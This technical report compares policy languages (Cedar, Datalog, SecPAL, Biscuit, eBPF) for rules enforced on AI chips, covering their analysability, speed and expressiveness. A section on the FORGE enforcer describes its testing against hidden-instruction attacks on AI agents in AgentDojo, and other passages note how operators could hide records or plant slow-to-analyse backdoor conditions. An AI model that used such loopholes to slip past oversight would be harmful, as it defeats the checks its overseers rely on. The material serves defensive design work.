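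Cutler and colleagues avoided quantifiers by using the fact that a Cedar rule can refer to only a limited number of entities. If a rule mentions only A and B, the tool adds statements about those two:

- A does not belong to A, and B does not belong to B.
- If A belongs to B, then A also belongs to every group that B belongs to.
- If B belongs to A, then B also belongs to every group that A belongs to.

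A and B cannot belong to each other, because the second statement would then imply that A belongs to itself, which the first rules out. The statements contain no quantifiers, so the problem stays decidable.

The Cedar developers have rejected features that would undermine this method. Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed a way to test a condition on every member of a set, such as "every chip in the cluster has a licence". The developers accepted the proposal in November 2023 but reversed the decision in May 2024, after finding that even a revised version was not analysable. A short rule with such a test can refer to any number of items, because the set can be any size.

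Dates caused a similar problem. The first design, which apg (2024) proposed on GitHub, stored the year, month, day and time as separate numbers. Torlak replied that the solver would need quantifiers to make sure that every date in a set was valid, for instance that none had a thirteenth month. The developers accepted a revised version a month later (Cedar's *datetime extension*, 2024). Cedar now represents a date as a single instant with millisecond precision, according to its list of data types.

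Cedar still allows some conditions that are slow to analyse, much like the SHA-256 backdoor. Cutler and colleagues describe multiplication only by a constant, but the operator reference also lets a rule multiply two facts. This condition could hide a backdoor:

```
context.a > 1 && context.b > 1 &&
context.a * context.b == 4611686014132420609
```

The condition holds only if both numbers are 2,147,483,647, a prime, and the solver has to factor the larger number to establish this. Specialised software can factor it quickly, but a general solver may be slow. An authority could keep analysis fast by rejecting policies that multiply two facts.

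### How fast Cedar is

Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar on three example applications, using 100,000 random requests for each size of application. On an Amazon server, the median decision took 4 to 5 microseconds for a file-sharing application and about 11 microseconds for a code-hosting one. Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, a widely used policy language, and 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships.

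These comparisons somewhat favour Cedar. Its designers ran the tests, and they used in-memory storage for OpenFGA that its developers had told them was mainly for debugging and not optimised. The times also exclude reading the policies and loading the data. But even on a processor 100 times slower, a decision would take about a millisecond, which is fast enough to approve the start of a workload, though probably too slow to inspect every instruction that passes through a guarantee processor.

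Decision time usually grows linearly with the size of the policy and its data. Cutler and colleagues say that comparing sets can make the growth quadratic, while Torlak's 2024 slide deck, *Cedar*, gives a cubic worst case. Either way, engineers could calculate a limit in advance, and it would be useful, unlike the limits for nested LOOP programs.

Analysis is also quick on small policies. In the 2024 tests, checking whether a rewritten policy was equivalent to the original took 75 milliseconds on average. Torlak's 2026 paper tested a demonstration tool on eight example applications. Each question typically took less than 20 milliseconds to translate and less than 40 to solve on a quad-core Intel i5 processor. The tool found possible mistakes, such as redundant rules, in three of the applications. But the largest application had only 15 rules, so these results are weak evidence of how analysis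 would perform on a treaty with hundreds.

### Proofs and differential testing

Cedar's developers write two versions of the engine. One is a model in Lean, which they use for proofs, and the other is the faster Rust program that customers run. Lean's website says that the models are about ten times smaller than the production code. Cutler and colleagues proved these properties of the model:

- If no permit rule matches, the engine denies the request.
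- If any forbid rule matches, the engine denies the request.
- If the engine allows a request, some permit rule matched.
- Skipping rules whose scope cannot match never changes the decision.
- A validated rule never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with text.

The developers use differential testing to check that the Rust program behaves like the model. They run both on the same random policies and requests, and any difference in the answers reveals a bug. AWS releases a new version only after the proofs and tests succeed. By 2026 the tests ran on about 100 million random inputs every night, according to *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026).

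Torlak's slides count 6 bugs found when proofs failed and 26 found by differential testing. The developers could fix these bugs, but careful programmers still made this many mistakes in a small language. Random tests may miss a difference that appears only for unusual inputs, such as one particular combination of nested groups.

This matters for chips because the analysis describes the Lean model, while the chip would run the Rust program or a smaller rewrite of it. If the two disagreed on some request, a government could approve a policy after a correct analysis and the chip could still behave differently. Iammongkol and colleagues ruled out this kind of gap for their gate by using EverParse, which generated the gate's C code along with a proof. Nobody appears to have published such a proof for a complete Cedar engine.

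### Comparison with Rego, XACML and Amazon's older tool

Most other policy languages offer more features or less complete analysis:

| Language | Difference from Cedar | Automatic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Rego, from the Open Policy Agent project | Authors can write complex searches and define for themselves what "allow" and "deny" mean, but a decision can take exponential time | Equivalence is undecidable for Datalog, the language on which Rego is based |
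| XACML, which uses XML | Slightly more general searching and text matching, but harder to read | Tools handle only parts of the language, and one of them can both miss violations and raise false alarms |
| AWS IAM, which controls access to Amazon's cloud services | Simpler, with no groups of entities or user-defined types | Amazon's Zelkova is sound but not complete |

Torlak reports that Zelkova answers about a billion questions a day, so automatic analysis of access rules already works on a large scale. The analysis is not complete, so it can warn about a request that could never happen. For governments reviewing a chip policy, soundness matters more than completeness, because a missed violation could let a rival shut down their data centres. A false alarm wastes their time and could give one side an excuse to delay an agreement.

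In 2024, AWS commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to compare several policy languages. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* says the aim was to identify threats common to all of them and the language features that reduce those threats. According to a forum post, *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, the researchers described a generic system that uses a policy language, listed the threats to it, and judged how well Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA dealt with each one.

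The report is a useful outside assessment, but AWS, which makes Cedar, paid for it. A generic threat model is also a weak guide to AI chips, where the owner of the hardware may be the attacker.

### How much a simpler language would lose

Unlike very simple rule formats, Cedar can compare one fact with another. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tried to rewrite Cedar's published example policies in a format that compares a field only with a constant, such as "chips ≤ 512". Even with added support for testing members of a collection, the format covered 8 of 35 conditions (23%). Another 24 needed to compare attributes of different entities, for example to check whether the requester owns the file.

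Chip rules would often need such comparisons too. The example rule compares the current time with the licence's expiry date, and an authority might want another rule to compare a cluster's size with a maximum stated in each licence. A simpler format could handle these rules if trusted code made the comparison first and supplied the result as a fact. The 23% figure comes from one researcher's classification of business examples such as document sharing and video streaming, so the share for chip rules could be quite different.

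Chernov also found a pitfall in translating between formats. The Brain API design allowed every request that no rule blocked, while Cedar denies every request that no rule permits. A direct translation would have allowed everything that Cedar's forbid rules did not match.

### Limits for chip rules

Cedar has no memory between requests. Mondl, Maisel and Brock, who used Cedar to control AI agents in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), call it "stateless by design" and note that this makes it hard to write rules about the order of actions. On a chip, a Cedar rule can compare a running total of operations with a limit, but other code has to keep the total.

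Cedar also cannot add up the members of a collection. If a training run uses 40 clusters, a rule cannot sum their chips to check that the total is at most 10,000. The rule's author could write out an addition with 40 terms, but would have to change it for a run with 41 clusters. Otherwise, the guarantee processor has to calculate the sum.

Chernov's other test suggests that this kind of restriction affects many rules in practice. Of 49 published policy templates for Kubernetes, a system for managing software on groups of computers, 45 tested the members of a collection, and 19 counted or summed them. Cedar's set operators could express the tests in some of the 45, but none of the counting or summing.

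Cedar's lack of recursion matters when authority passes through several parties. Suppose a treaty body licenses a national regulator, which licenses a cloud company, which licenses a data centre. Cedar can check that the data centre belongs under the treaty body if the guarantee processor records each licence as membership of a group. But it cannot check that every licence is still current in a chain of arbitrary length, because that requires repeating a test at each link. The authority would have to set a maximum length for the chain and write out the test for each link.

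## Datalog rules

Datalog, a rule language from 1977, supports recursion, which Cedar leaves out. A Datalog rule can build on its own earlier conclusions, so a short policy can trace a model's training history or a chain of licences of any length. Evaluation still always terminates, but no algorithm can always tell whether one recursive policy allows everything that another allows.

### Facts and rules

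A Datalog fact names a relation and the items it connects. For example, `parent(b, a)` means that training run b started from the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) produced by run a. A rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, separated by `:-`, which means "if". Commas between conditions mean "and". Words that start with a capital letter are variables.

Suppose an authority decides that model weights may leave a cluster only if every training run in their ancestry has passed its safety evaluation. The guarantee processor has these facts about five runs:

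```
run(a).  run(b).  run(c).  run(d).  run(e).
parent(b, a).  parent(c, b).  parent(d, c).  parent(e, a).
passed(a).  passed(c).  passed(d).  passed(e).
```

Run b has not passed. The policy needs three rules:

```
blocked(X)  :- run(X), not passed(X).
blocked(X)  :- parent(X, Y), blocked(Y).
mayLeave(X) :- run(X), not blocked(X).
```

A run is blocked if it has not passed, or if it started from the weights of a blocked run. Weights may leave if the run that produced them is not blocked. The rule about starting weights is recursive because "blocked" appears in both its conclusion and its conditions.

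### Computing the fixed point

The policy engine applies the two rules for "blocked" repeatedly until they produce nothing new:

| Round | New conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blocked(b) | b has not passed |
| 2 | blocked(c) | c started from b |
| 3 | blocked(d) | d started from c |
| 4 | None | |

The engine has now reached a fixed point, where the rules add no new facts. It then applies the last rule and derives that the weights from a and e may leave. Runs c and d both passed their own evaluations, so a policy that checked only a run and its parent would have released d. Cedar could reach the right decision through its groups, but only if trusted code first recorded each run as a member of its parent and put every run without a pass into a special group.

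Evaluation always stops because Datalog has no function symbols, which would let a rule build new items from old ones. If Datalog allowed the rule `run(next(X)) :- run(X)`, the engine would start from `run(a)` and derive `run(next(a))`, `run(next(next(a)))` and so on forever. Without function symbols, five runs allow only five possible "blocked" facts. Every round except the last adds at least one, so there can be at most six rounds. In general, a relation with k columns can hold at most N^k facts about N items.

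False records can't make the engine run forever either. If an operator added `parent(a, d)`, the ancestry would form a loop, and a simple program that followed each run's parents might never finish. The Datalog engine would derive that a and e are also blocked, then stop.

### Negation has to wait

Plain Datalog has no "not", and adding it makes the order of evaluation matter. If the engine had applied the last rule in round 1, before it had derived that any run was blocked, it would have released all five. As *On relating CTL to Datalog* explains, the engine therefore works in layers, called strata. It derives every conclusion in one layer before it evaluates rules in a higher layer that negate them.

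This works only if no relation depends on its own negation. These rules for putting clusters on standby break that condition:

```
active(X)  :- cluster(X), not standby(X).
standby(X) :- cluster(X), not active(X).
```

If one rule makes a cluster active when it is not on standby, and another puts it on standby when it is not active, either state is consistent, so two engines could give different answers. The rule `active(X) :- cluster(X), not active(X)` has no consistent answer for any cluster. A guarantee processor can detect both problems before installing a policy by listing which relations depend on which and looking for a loop that passes through a "not".

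Negation also creates a loophole. Datalog treats any fact that it cannot derive as false, so an operator who hid the record `parent(c, b)` could export the weights from c and d. Krötzsch (2016), in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*, points out that without negation, adding facts never withdraws a conclusion. Hiding facts from a negation-free policy therefore never gains anyone a permission. An authority could write the ancestry rule this way if each training record stated all the weights that a run started from:

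```
clean(X) :- scratch(X), passed(X).
clean(X) :- onlyParent(X, Y), passed(X), clean(Y).
```

`scratch(a)` records that run a used no earlier weights, and `onlyParent(b, a)` records that run b started only from run a's weights. An operator who hid any of these records would lose permission to export. A run that merged two models would need another rule and a record naming both parents.

### How much work a policy can require

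The cost of evaluating Datalog depends on whether the facts or the rules grow. Krötzsch gives the exact results:

- **Fixed rules, growing facts:** the problem is P-complete. The time needed grows as a polynomial in the number of facts, and the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- **Fixed facts, growing rules:** the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the policy.
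- **Both growing:** the problem is also EXPTIME-complete.

*On relating CTL to Datalog* reports that negation in layers leaves the first two results unchanged.

The polynomial limit comes from replacing variables with items in every possible way. A rule with M variables has N^M versions if there are N items. The recursive rule for "blocked" has two variables, so 10,000 runs give 100 million versions, and a rule with five variables would have 10^20. Once no variables remain, the engine can draw every conclusion in time proportional to the size of the expanded policy. Real engines are faster because they consider only combinations that match existing facts.

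Exponential running time is unavoidable in general because a short policy can count to an exponentially large number. A relation with n columns that each hold 0 or 1 can represent every number from 0 to 2^n − 1. Krötzsch shows how a few rules per column can define "the next number", and how a policy can use these numbers as the time steps of a Turing machine. The machine always stops at the last number, but it may take exponentially many steps to get there.

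The construction needs relations with an unlimited number of columns. An authority could therefore cap the number of variables in each rule. With at most two variables per rule, a 50-rule policy about 1,000 items expands to no more than 50 million rules, a limit engineers can calculate before installation.

### Comparing two policies

A government reviewing an update may want to know whether the new policy allows everything the old one did. If neither policy has recursion or negation, a simple test answers this question. Suppose the old policy is:

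```
allow(C) :- inCluster(C, K), licensedBy(K, R), accredited(R).
```

The new policy drops the last condition. The reviewer invents a chip c1, a cluster k1 and a regulator r1, and supplies only the facts that the old rule needs: `inCluster(c1, k1)`, `licensedBy(k1, r1)` and `accredited(r1)`. The new policy allows c1. This test covers every case, because any real chip that the old rule allows has facts with the same pattern, so the new rule will allow that chip too.

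To test the other direction, the reviewer supplies only `inCluster(c1, k1)` and `licensedBy(k1, r1)`. The old policy denies c1, so the new policy allows something the old one did not. A policy with several rules needs one test for each pattern of facts that can lead to "allow". If the rules are not recursive, the list is finite, though it can be exponentially longer than the policy.

A recursive policy can have infinitely many patterns. These rules recognise a series of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing brackets:

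```
s(X, Y) :- open(X, U), close(U, Y).
s(X, Y) :- open(X, U), s(U, V), close(V, Y).
```

The facts `open(1, 2)`, `open(2, 3)`, `close(3, 4)` and `close(4, 5)` encode the string (()), and the engine derives `s(1, 5)`. A policy author can translate any context-free grammar into rules this way, with at most a special case for the empty string. One such policy contains another exactly when its grammar generates every string that the other's grammar generates. No algorithm can decide this for all context-free grammars, so none can decide containment for all recursive Datalog policies.

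Several restricted cases are easier. The results below come from Bourhis, Krötzsch and Rudolph (2014), in *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments*, from *Queries with Guarded Negation* (2012) and from Krötzsch's lecture:

| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does one policy contain another, if neither has recursion or negation? | Yes |
| Does a policy without recursion or negation contain a recursive one? | Yes, but the time can be triply exponential (2^2^2^n) |
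| Does one recursive policy contain another, if each derived relation has only one column? | Yes, but the time can be doubly exponential (2^2^n) |
| Does one recursive policy contain another, if all negation is "guarded"? | Yes, but the time can be doubly exponential |
| Does one policy contain another, if neither has recursion but both use negation freely? | No |
| Does one recursive policy contain another, with no further restriction? | No |

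Removing recursion is therefore not enough if authors can use negation freely. In a guarded policy, the items in a rule's conclusion must appear together in one of its ordinary conditions, and so must the items in each negated condition. The three rules for "blocked" and "mayLeave" satisfy this. A policy that defined a two-column relation `ancestor(X, Y)` and blocked every run with a failed ancestor would make the same decisions, but its ancestor rule would not be guarded. So the way an author writes a policy can determine whether a general method of analysis applies.

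Doubly exponential time is a worst case, but 2^2^n already has 309 digits when n is 10. An authority would need to test this kind of analysis on realistic policies before relying on it.

### The undecidable safety question

Computer scientists met a similar obstacle in access control before Datalog existed. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system as a table of who holds which rights over what. Users change the table with commands that check for certain rights and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy users and files. Although the commands contain no loops, the paper proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a given right could ever reach someone who did not already have it.

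Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine:

1. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a user, who owns the user standing for the next cell.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the user holds over itself. The user at the machine's current position also holds a right that represents the machine's state.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks these rights and replaces them. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user.
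4. A particular right appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state.

The difficulty comes from running simple commands any number of times while creating new users. Without commands that create users or files, the question becomes decidable, though still very hard (PSPACE-complete). It is also decidable if each command makes only one change, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later reported two errors in the 1976 paper in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. One is in the proof of how hard the single-change case is, a proof separate from the Turing machine argument.

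A single Datalog decision avoids the problem because the facts do not change during evaluation. The problem can return if licence holders may issue further licences and a reviewer asks what anyone could ever be allowed to do.

### Delegation and trust management

Trust-management languages decide requests between organisations that may not know each other. They ask whether the signed statements submitted with a request, together with the local policy, prove that it is allowed. Datalog suits this question because it can follow a chain of statements and always gives an answer. The chain of current licences that Cedar could not check takes two rules:

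```
authorised(X) :- treatyBody(X).
authorised(X) :- licence(Y, X, Expiry), authorised(Y),
                 now(T), T < Expiry.
```

Binder, a language from 2002, extended Datalog with a way to mark who made each statement. RT, a family of languages from the same period, let one organisation define a role, such as "accredited inspector", in terms of another organisation's roles.

SecPAL, which Becker, Fournet and Gordon, in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, presented in 2007, looks more like English. Its software translates policies into Datalog with added constraints, such as expiry dates. A treaty body could delegate licensing like this:

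```
Treaty says x can say_0 y is licensed if x is a regulator
Treaty says Agency is a regulator
Agency says Centre is licensed
```

The engine derives that the treaty body regards Centre as licensed. The 0 stops Agency from delegating its authority. With an infinity sign instead, Agency could let regional offices issue licences, and those offices could delegate further.

SecPAL evaluates a constraint only after every variable in it has a value. Becker and colleagues explain that mixing kinds of constraint can otherwise make a language undecidable. They also allow "not" in queries about a request but exclude it from policy statements. With these restrictions, decision time stays polynomial in the number of statements. Becker and colleagues report that the evaluation method of XrML, an earlier rights language, was not guaranteed to stop.

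Becker and colleagues noted in 2007 that organisations made little use of such languages, and suspected that they were too hard to use. One descendant is Biscuit, an open-source format for access tokens, which are small signed files that prove what their holder may do. The issuer signs a first block containing rights. Any holder can then add a block of restrictions without contacting the issuer, but later blocks cannot add rights. Biscuit's documentation gives an example token with four rights that takes up 249 bytes, and 385 bytes after the holder limits it to reading one file.

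A chip licence could work the same way. A regulator could issue a licence to a cloud company, and the company could narrow it for one data centre. The chip would need only the regulator's public key to check the narrowed licence. Biscuit leaves revocation to other systems, so cancelling a licence early would require a separate mechanism.

Tokens contain rules from outside, so whoever writes them could exploit Datalog's exponential running time. An early Haskell version of Biscuit stopped by default after 1,000 facts, 100 rounds or one millisecond, and a later version of Biscuit also limits facts, rounds and time. Eclipse, the open-source foundation that hosts the project, lists code changes up to 23 November 2026, so developers still maintain Biscuit, but this doesn't show how many organisations use it.

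### Datalog for AI agents

Cedar's lack of memory made it hard for Mondl and colleagues to write rules about the order of an AI agent's actions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with FORGE, a program that stands between an agent and the tools it uses, such as email. It works in three steps:

1. FORGE records each message, tool call and result, and which earlier events may have influenced it.
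2. When the agent attempts an action, FORGE pauses it and collects facts about the action, the user's identity and the events that led to it.
3. Soufflé, a Datalog engine, applies the policy. FORGE blocks the action if the engine derives "deny". Otherwise it lets the action through if the engine derives "allow", and uses a default decision if the engine derives neither.

One of the policies has almost the same structure as the ancestry example. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. FORGE blocks an email to an outsider if the email is tainted and also depends on sensitive data.

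With 32 agents working at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server, or 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. When Palumbo and colleagues replayed recorded requests, the server handled about 24,000 decisions a second. These speeds would be ample for approving exports of model weights, but a guarantee processor would probably have less computing power than their server.

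The effect on the agents' work was larger. Palumbo and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. Adding FORGE's rules to a simple existing defence cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, and the average run time rose from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds.

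Accurate records matter as much as the rules. FORGE assumes that an AI model's message depends on everything in its conversation history. This assumption can add dependencies that don't exist and so block harmless actions, but a missing dependency could let a forbidden action through. Records of a chip's training runs would involve the same trade-off.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also turns an agent's actions into Datalog. It builds a graph that connects each conclusion to the rule and facts behind it, and uses the graph for probabilistic checks. On a chip, such a graph could show an inspector which failed evaluation blocked an export.

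### Totals, arithmetic and maximum values

Plain Datalog cannot count. Krötzsch notes that it cannot even determine whether the number of items in a database is even. Many engines therefore add totals. In Soufflé's notation, this rule adds up the chips in all the clusters that a training run uses, which Cedar cannot do:

```
total(R, N) :- run(R), N = sum C : { uses(R, K), chips(K, C) }.
```

Evaluation still stops if the engine finishes the "uses" and "chips" relations before it adds anything up. But totals create the same loophole as negation. If a policy allows runs of up to 10,000 chips, an operator could get a larger run approved by hiding a cluster. Totals can also come out too low because a Datalog relation is a set, which keeps only one copy of each fact. If one rule first listed only the sizes of a run's clusters, two clusters of 512 chips would produce the same fact, and the total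 would be 512 instead of 1,024.

A total that depends on itself can leave a policy without a consistent answer:

```
uses(R, K) :- requested(R, K), total(R, N), N <= 10000.
```

Suppose a run requests one cluster of 12,000 chips. If the run does not use the cluster, the run's total is 0, so the rule assigns the cluster to it. The total is then 12,000, so the rule no longer applies. The rule's author can avoid this contradiction by adding up the requested clusters instead of the assigned ones.

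Arithmetic inside recursion can remove the guarantee that evaluation stops. This rule measures how many generations of training lie behind a run:

```
depth(X, N + 1) :- parent(X, Y), depth(Y, N).
```

It works on honest records. But if the records contain a loop that includes a run with a known depth, the depth grows on every pass, and the engine never reaches a fixed point unless a limit on the size of numbers stops it. Grohe and Schwandtner (2009), in *The Complexity of Datalog on Linear Orders*, show that if a program can only compare numbers, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether the program derives any answer. If the program can step from each number to the next without limit, as it can by adding 1, the question is undecidable.

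Lattice-based Datalog, which the programming language Flix offers, allows some of these calculations in a controlled way. The engine keeps one value for each item and combines new values with it, for example by taking the maximum, instead of collecting every value it derives. Suppose each training run has a risk rating of low, medium or high, and inherits the highest rating in its ancestry. Each run's rating can rise at most twice, so the ratings of 10,000 runs can rise at most 20,000 times in total, even if the records contain loops.

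The engine is guaranteed to stop with a single answer if no value can keep changing in the same direction forever and a rise in one value never causes a fall in another. The greatest depth of a run's ancestry fails the first condition because a loop can raise it forever. The smallest depth meets both conditions with the directions reversed, since it can only fall and never goes below zero. Other versions of Datalog keep only the highest or lowest whole number for each item and restrict multiplication, which also makes evaluation decidable.

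None of these extensions makes policies easier to compare. Containment is undecidable for any language that includes all of recursive Datalog, so an authority that wants to compare policies automatically also has to restrict recursion.

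## Programs with bounded loops

A policy with bounded loops is a small ordinary program. It can store values, do arithmetic, branch and repeat steps, but software must be able to establish a limit for every loop in advance. Such a program can add up the chips in 40 clusters, which Cedar can't do, but working out everything the program allows is harder.

The best-known example is eBPF, a bytecode (a compact set of instructions for a simple imaginary processor) that runs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Developers write programs in C or Rust, compile them to eBPF and load them into the kernel to filter network traffic or enforce security rules. Faulty kernel code can crash the whole computer, so a program called the verifier checks each eBPF program when it is loaded, before it may run. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains that programs can then run at full speed without slow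 checks while they run.

### How the verifier explores a program

The verifier simulates the program without real data. For each value, it tracks the type and the range of possible numbers. At a branch, it follows one path and saves the other for later. Suppose a policy uses the first byte of a message to choose one of five limits:

```
slot = message[0];
if (slot < 5)
    limit = limits[slot];
```

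A byte can be any number from 0 to 255. The "if" splits this range into 0–4 and 5–255, and only the first path reads the list of limits. Every index from 0 to 4 is inside the list, so the verifier accepts the program. Without the "if", the verifier would reject the program, because a sender could use an index such as 200 to make it read other memory, perhaps including a secret key.

The number of paths can double with every branch. To save work, the verifier drops a path that reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier path has covered. It also rejects any program that would take too many simulated instructions to check. Until Linux 5.2, a program could have at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier would simulate at most about 128,000. Both limits are now one million, but the kernel still limits programs from users without special privileges to 4,096 instructions, according to *Did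 you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023).

### From no loops to bounded loops

The original verifier rejected every program that contained a loop. The kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes a first step that looks for loops in the program's possible jumps before the simulation starts. Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, notes that rejecting all loops worked but ruled out many useful programs. Developers often had the compiler unroll a loop by copying its body once for each iteration. This made programs longer and wasn't always possible.

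In June 2019, Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf: introduce bounded loops*, changed the verifier to simulate every iteration. If the program returns to exactly the same state, the verifier reports an infinite loop. If the states keep changing, the limit of one million instructions eventually applies. The loop that subtracts 2 from n until n equals 0 can have three outcomes:

- **n starts at 6:** n becomes 4, 2 and 0, the loop ends, and the verifier accepts the program.
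- **n starts at 7:** n skips past 0 and keeps changing, so the simulation reaches the limit and the verifier rejects the program.
- **n comes from a message:** n could be any number both before and after the subtraction, so the state repeats and the verifier rejects the program, even if senders only ever use small even numbers.

The limit also excludes some harmless loops. Counting to a million takes about two million instructions, which a modern processor can run in a few milliseconds, but the simulation would stop halfway. Nested loops reach the limit sooner. A 100-step loop with a 20-instruction body takes at least 2,000 simulated instructions, and three nested 100-step loops around the same body take at least 20 million.

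Later features let the kernel control the repetition. *Add bpf_loop helper* (Koong, 2021) introduced a helper, a kernel function that eBPF programs can call. The program passes the loop body to the helper, which runs it a set number of times. Linux 6.4 added numeric iterators in 2023, which let a program get the numbers in a range from the kernel one at a time.

| Kind of loop | Maximum iterations | What the verifier simulates |
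|---|---|---|
| Unrolled by the compiler | As many copies as fit in the program | Every copy |
| Bounded loop (2019) | As many as fit in one million simulated instructions | Every iteration |
| `bpf_loop` helper (2021) | 2^23, or about 8.4 million | The body, but not every iteration |
| Numeric iterator (2023) | The same as for `bpf_loop` | Two states, however long the range |

The limit for the helper comes from eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_loop*, and Nakryiko, who added the iterators, gave them the same one.

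Bounded loops always end, but they may not end soon enough. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) describe a program they wrote with nested `bpf_loop` calls, which passed the verifier and ran for 800 seconds. They calculated that a similar program could run for millions of years. A guarantee processor that offered helpers like `bpf_loop` would also need an instruction budget or a timer.

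### Counting approvals for an update

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for a rule that a flexHEG device should install new firmware only if k of n authorised signers approve it. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the hash of the new firmware.
2. Go through the submitted list of signer names and signatures. Skip any name that is not authorised or that already has a valid signature.
3. Check each remaining signature against that signer's public key, and count the signer if the signature is valid.
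4. Accept the update as soon as the count reaches k. If the list ends first, reject it.

Skipping names already counted stops one signer from approving three times. But the loop has no fixed limit, because whoever submits the update decides how long the list is. An operator could submit a million false signatures under one authorised name, and the processor would check them all.

A bounded version goes through the signers instead of the submitted list. For a rule that needs 3 of 5 signers, the update file has five signature slots, and a signer who has not approved leaves a slot of zeros:

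```
valid = 0
for i = 1 to 5:
    if verify(key[i], hash, signature[i]):
        valid = valid + 1
allow if valid >= 3
```

Each signer has one slot, so the program needs no list of names. If the five keys are different, no signer can count twice. Unrolling the loop gives the same program without repetition:

```
valid = 0
if verify(key[1], hash, signature[1]): valid = valid + 1
if verify(key[2], hash, signature[2]): valid = valid + 1
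if verify(key[3], hash, signature[3]): valid = valid + 1
if verify(key[4], hash, signature[4]): valid = valid + 1
if verify(key[5], hash, signature[5]): valid = valid + 1
allow if valid >= 3
```

If signers 1, 3 and 4 approve, the count after each line is 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the program allows the update. If only signers 2 and 5 approve, the count ends at 2 and the program denies the update.

With five signers, each signature check can succeed or fail, which gives 32 paths through the program. Paths with the same count of valid signatures after a given check behave identically from then on, so a verifier that drops repeated states would simulate 15 signature checks instead of 31. With 20 signers, it would simulate 210 checks. If it kept the repeated states, it would simulate 1,048,575, which would exceed the limit of one million instructions.

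The rule also fits in a fixed table. Trusted code checks the signatures and sets one bit for each signer, and the table lists every group of three signers. The leftmost bit stands for signer 1:

```
11100  11010  11001  10110  10101
10011  01110  01101  01011  00111
```

The engine allows the update if the signers' bits include every 1 in at least one of these ten rows. The eight-rule gate tests permissions the same way, although ten rows would need a second group of rules. Approvals from signers 1, 3 and 4 give 10110, which matches the fourth row, while approvals from signers 2 and 5 give 01001, which matches none.

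The table grows quickly, and a rule requiring 14 of 20 signers would take 38,760 rows. Trusted code could count the approvals instead, and the table would then need one row, containing the number 3. If some types of update needed more signatures than others, the table would have one row for each type.

| Version | What the policy contains | What built-in code does |
|---|---|---|
| flexHEG pseudocode | Checks on names, counting, comparison with k | Hashes the firmware, verifies signatures, stores lists of names |
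| Bounded or unrolled loop | Counting, comparison with 3 | Hashes the firmware, verifies signatures |
| Table with ten rows | The groups of signers that are enough | Hashes the firmware, verifies signatures, sets the bits, compares them with the rows |
| Table with one row | The number 3 | Hashes the firmware, verifies signatures, counts, compares |

All four leave the heaviest computation to built-in functions. Hashing a one-megabyte update with SHA-256 takes more than a million rounds of calculation, so doing it in an ordinary bounded loop would exceed eBPF's limit.

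The single row is the easiest version of this rule to review, but the other versions are easier to change. Suppose signers 1 and 2 belong to one alliance and signers 3, 4 and 5 to another, and the governments decide that both alliances must approve. They could delete the last row of the ten-row table or add a few lines to the loop. The one-row version would need new firmware because its built-in code only counts approvals.

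### What the verifier guarantees

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists six properties that eBPF is meant to ensure: a program uses only memory it may access, treats data as the correct type, releases locks and other resources, eventually stops, avoids undefined operations, and stays within its limited stack memory.

None of these properties guarantees that a program enforces the rule its author intended. The verifier would accept the 3-of-5 program if its last line were `valid >= 0`, which allows every update. It would also accept the program if the loop used `key[1]` where it should use `key[i]`. Signer 1 could then approve an update alone by copying one signature into all five slots.

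A reviewer could replace `verify` with a stand-in and test all 32 combinations of valid and invalid signatures. This would expose the first mistake but not the second, which is in the key that the program passes to `verify`. A larger policy, like any program with an instruction budget, could have too many possible inputs to test.

The verifier also protects mainly against mistakes, not attacks. Jia, Qin and colleagues write that eBPF in practice no longer aims to run programs from untrusted users. One reason is Spectre, a family of attacks that infer secrets from instructions a processor runs ahead of time and then discards. Another is that researchers keep finding bugs in the verifier. On an AI chip, signatures would limit who could install a policy. But a government that distrusted one of the signers could not treat approval by such a verifier as proof that a policy was harmless, especially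 if the policy ran beside the chip's secret keys.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

Jia, Qin and colleagues searched the change histories of three eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers made because the verifier rejected a safe program. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. BMC, which speeds up a data-caching system, could in principle have been two programs, but its developers had to split it into seven.

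In 22 cases, developers had to steer the compiler toward code the verifier would accept. In Cilium, a networking project, the compiler copied a memory address with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier then treated the address as an ordinary number and rejected the program for using it to read memory. The developers fixed this by writing the copy in low-level code that the compiler would not change.

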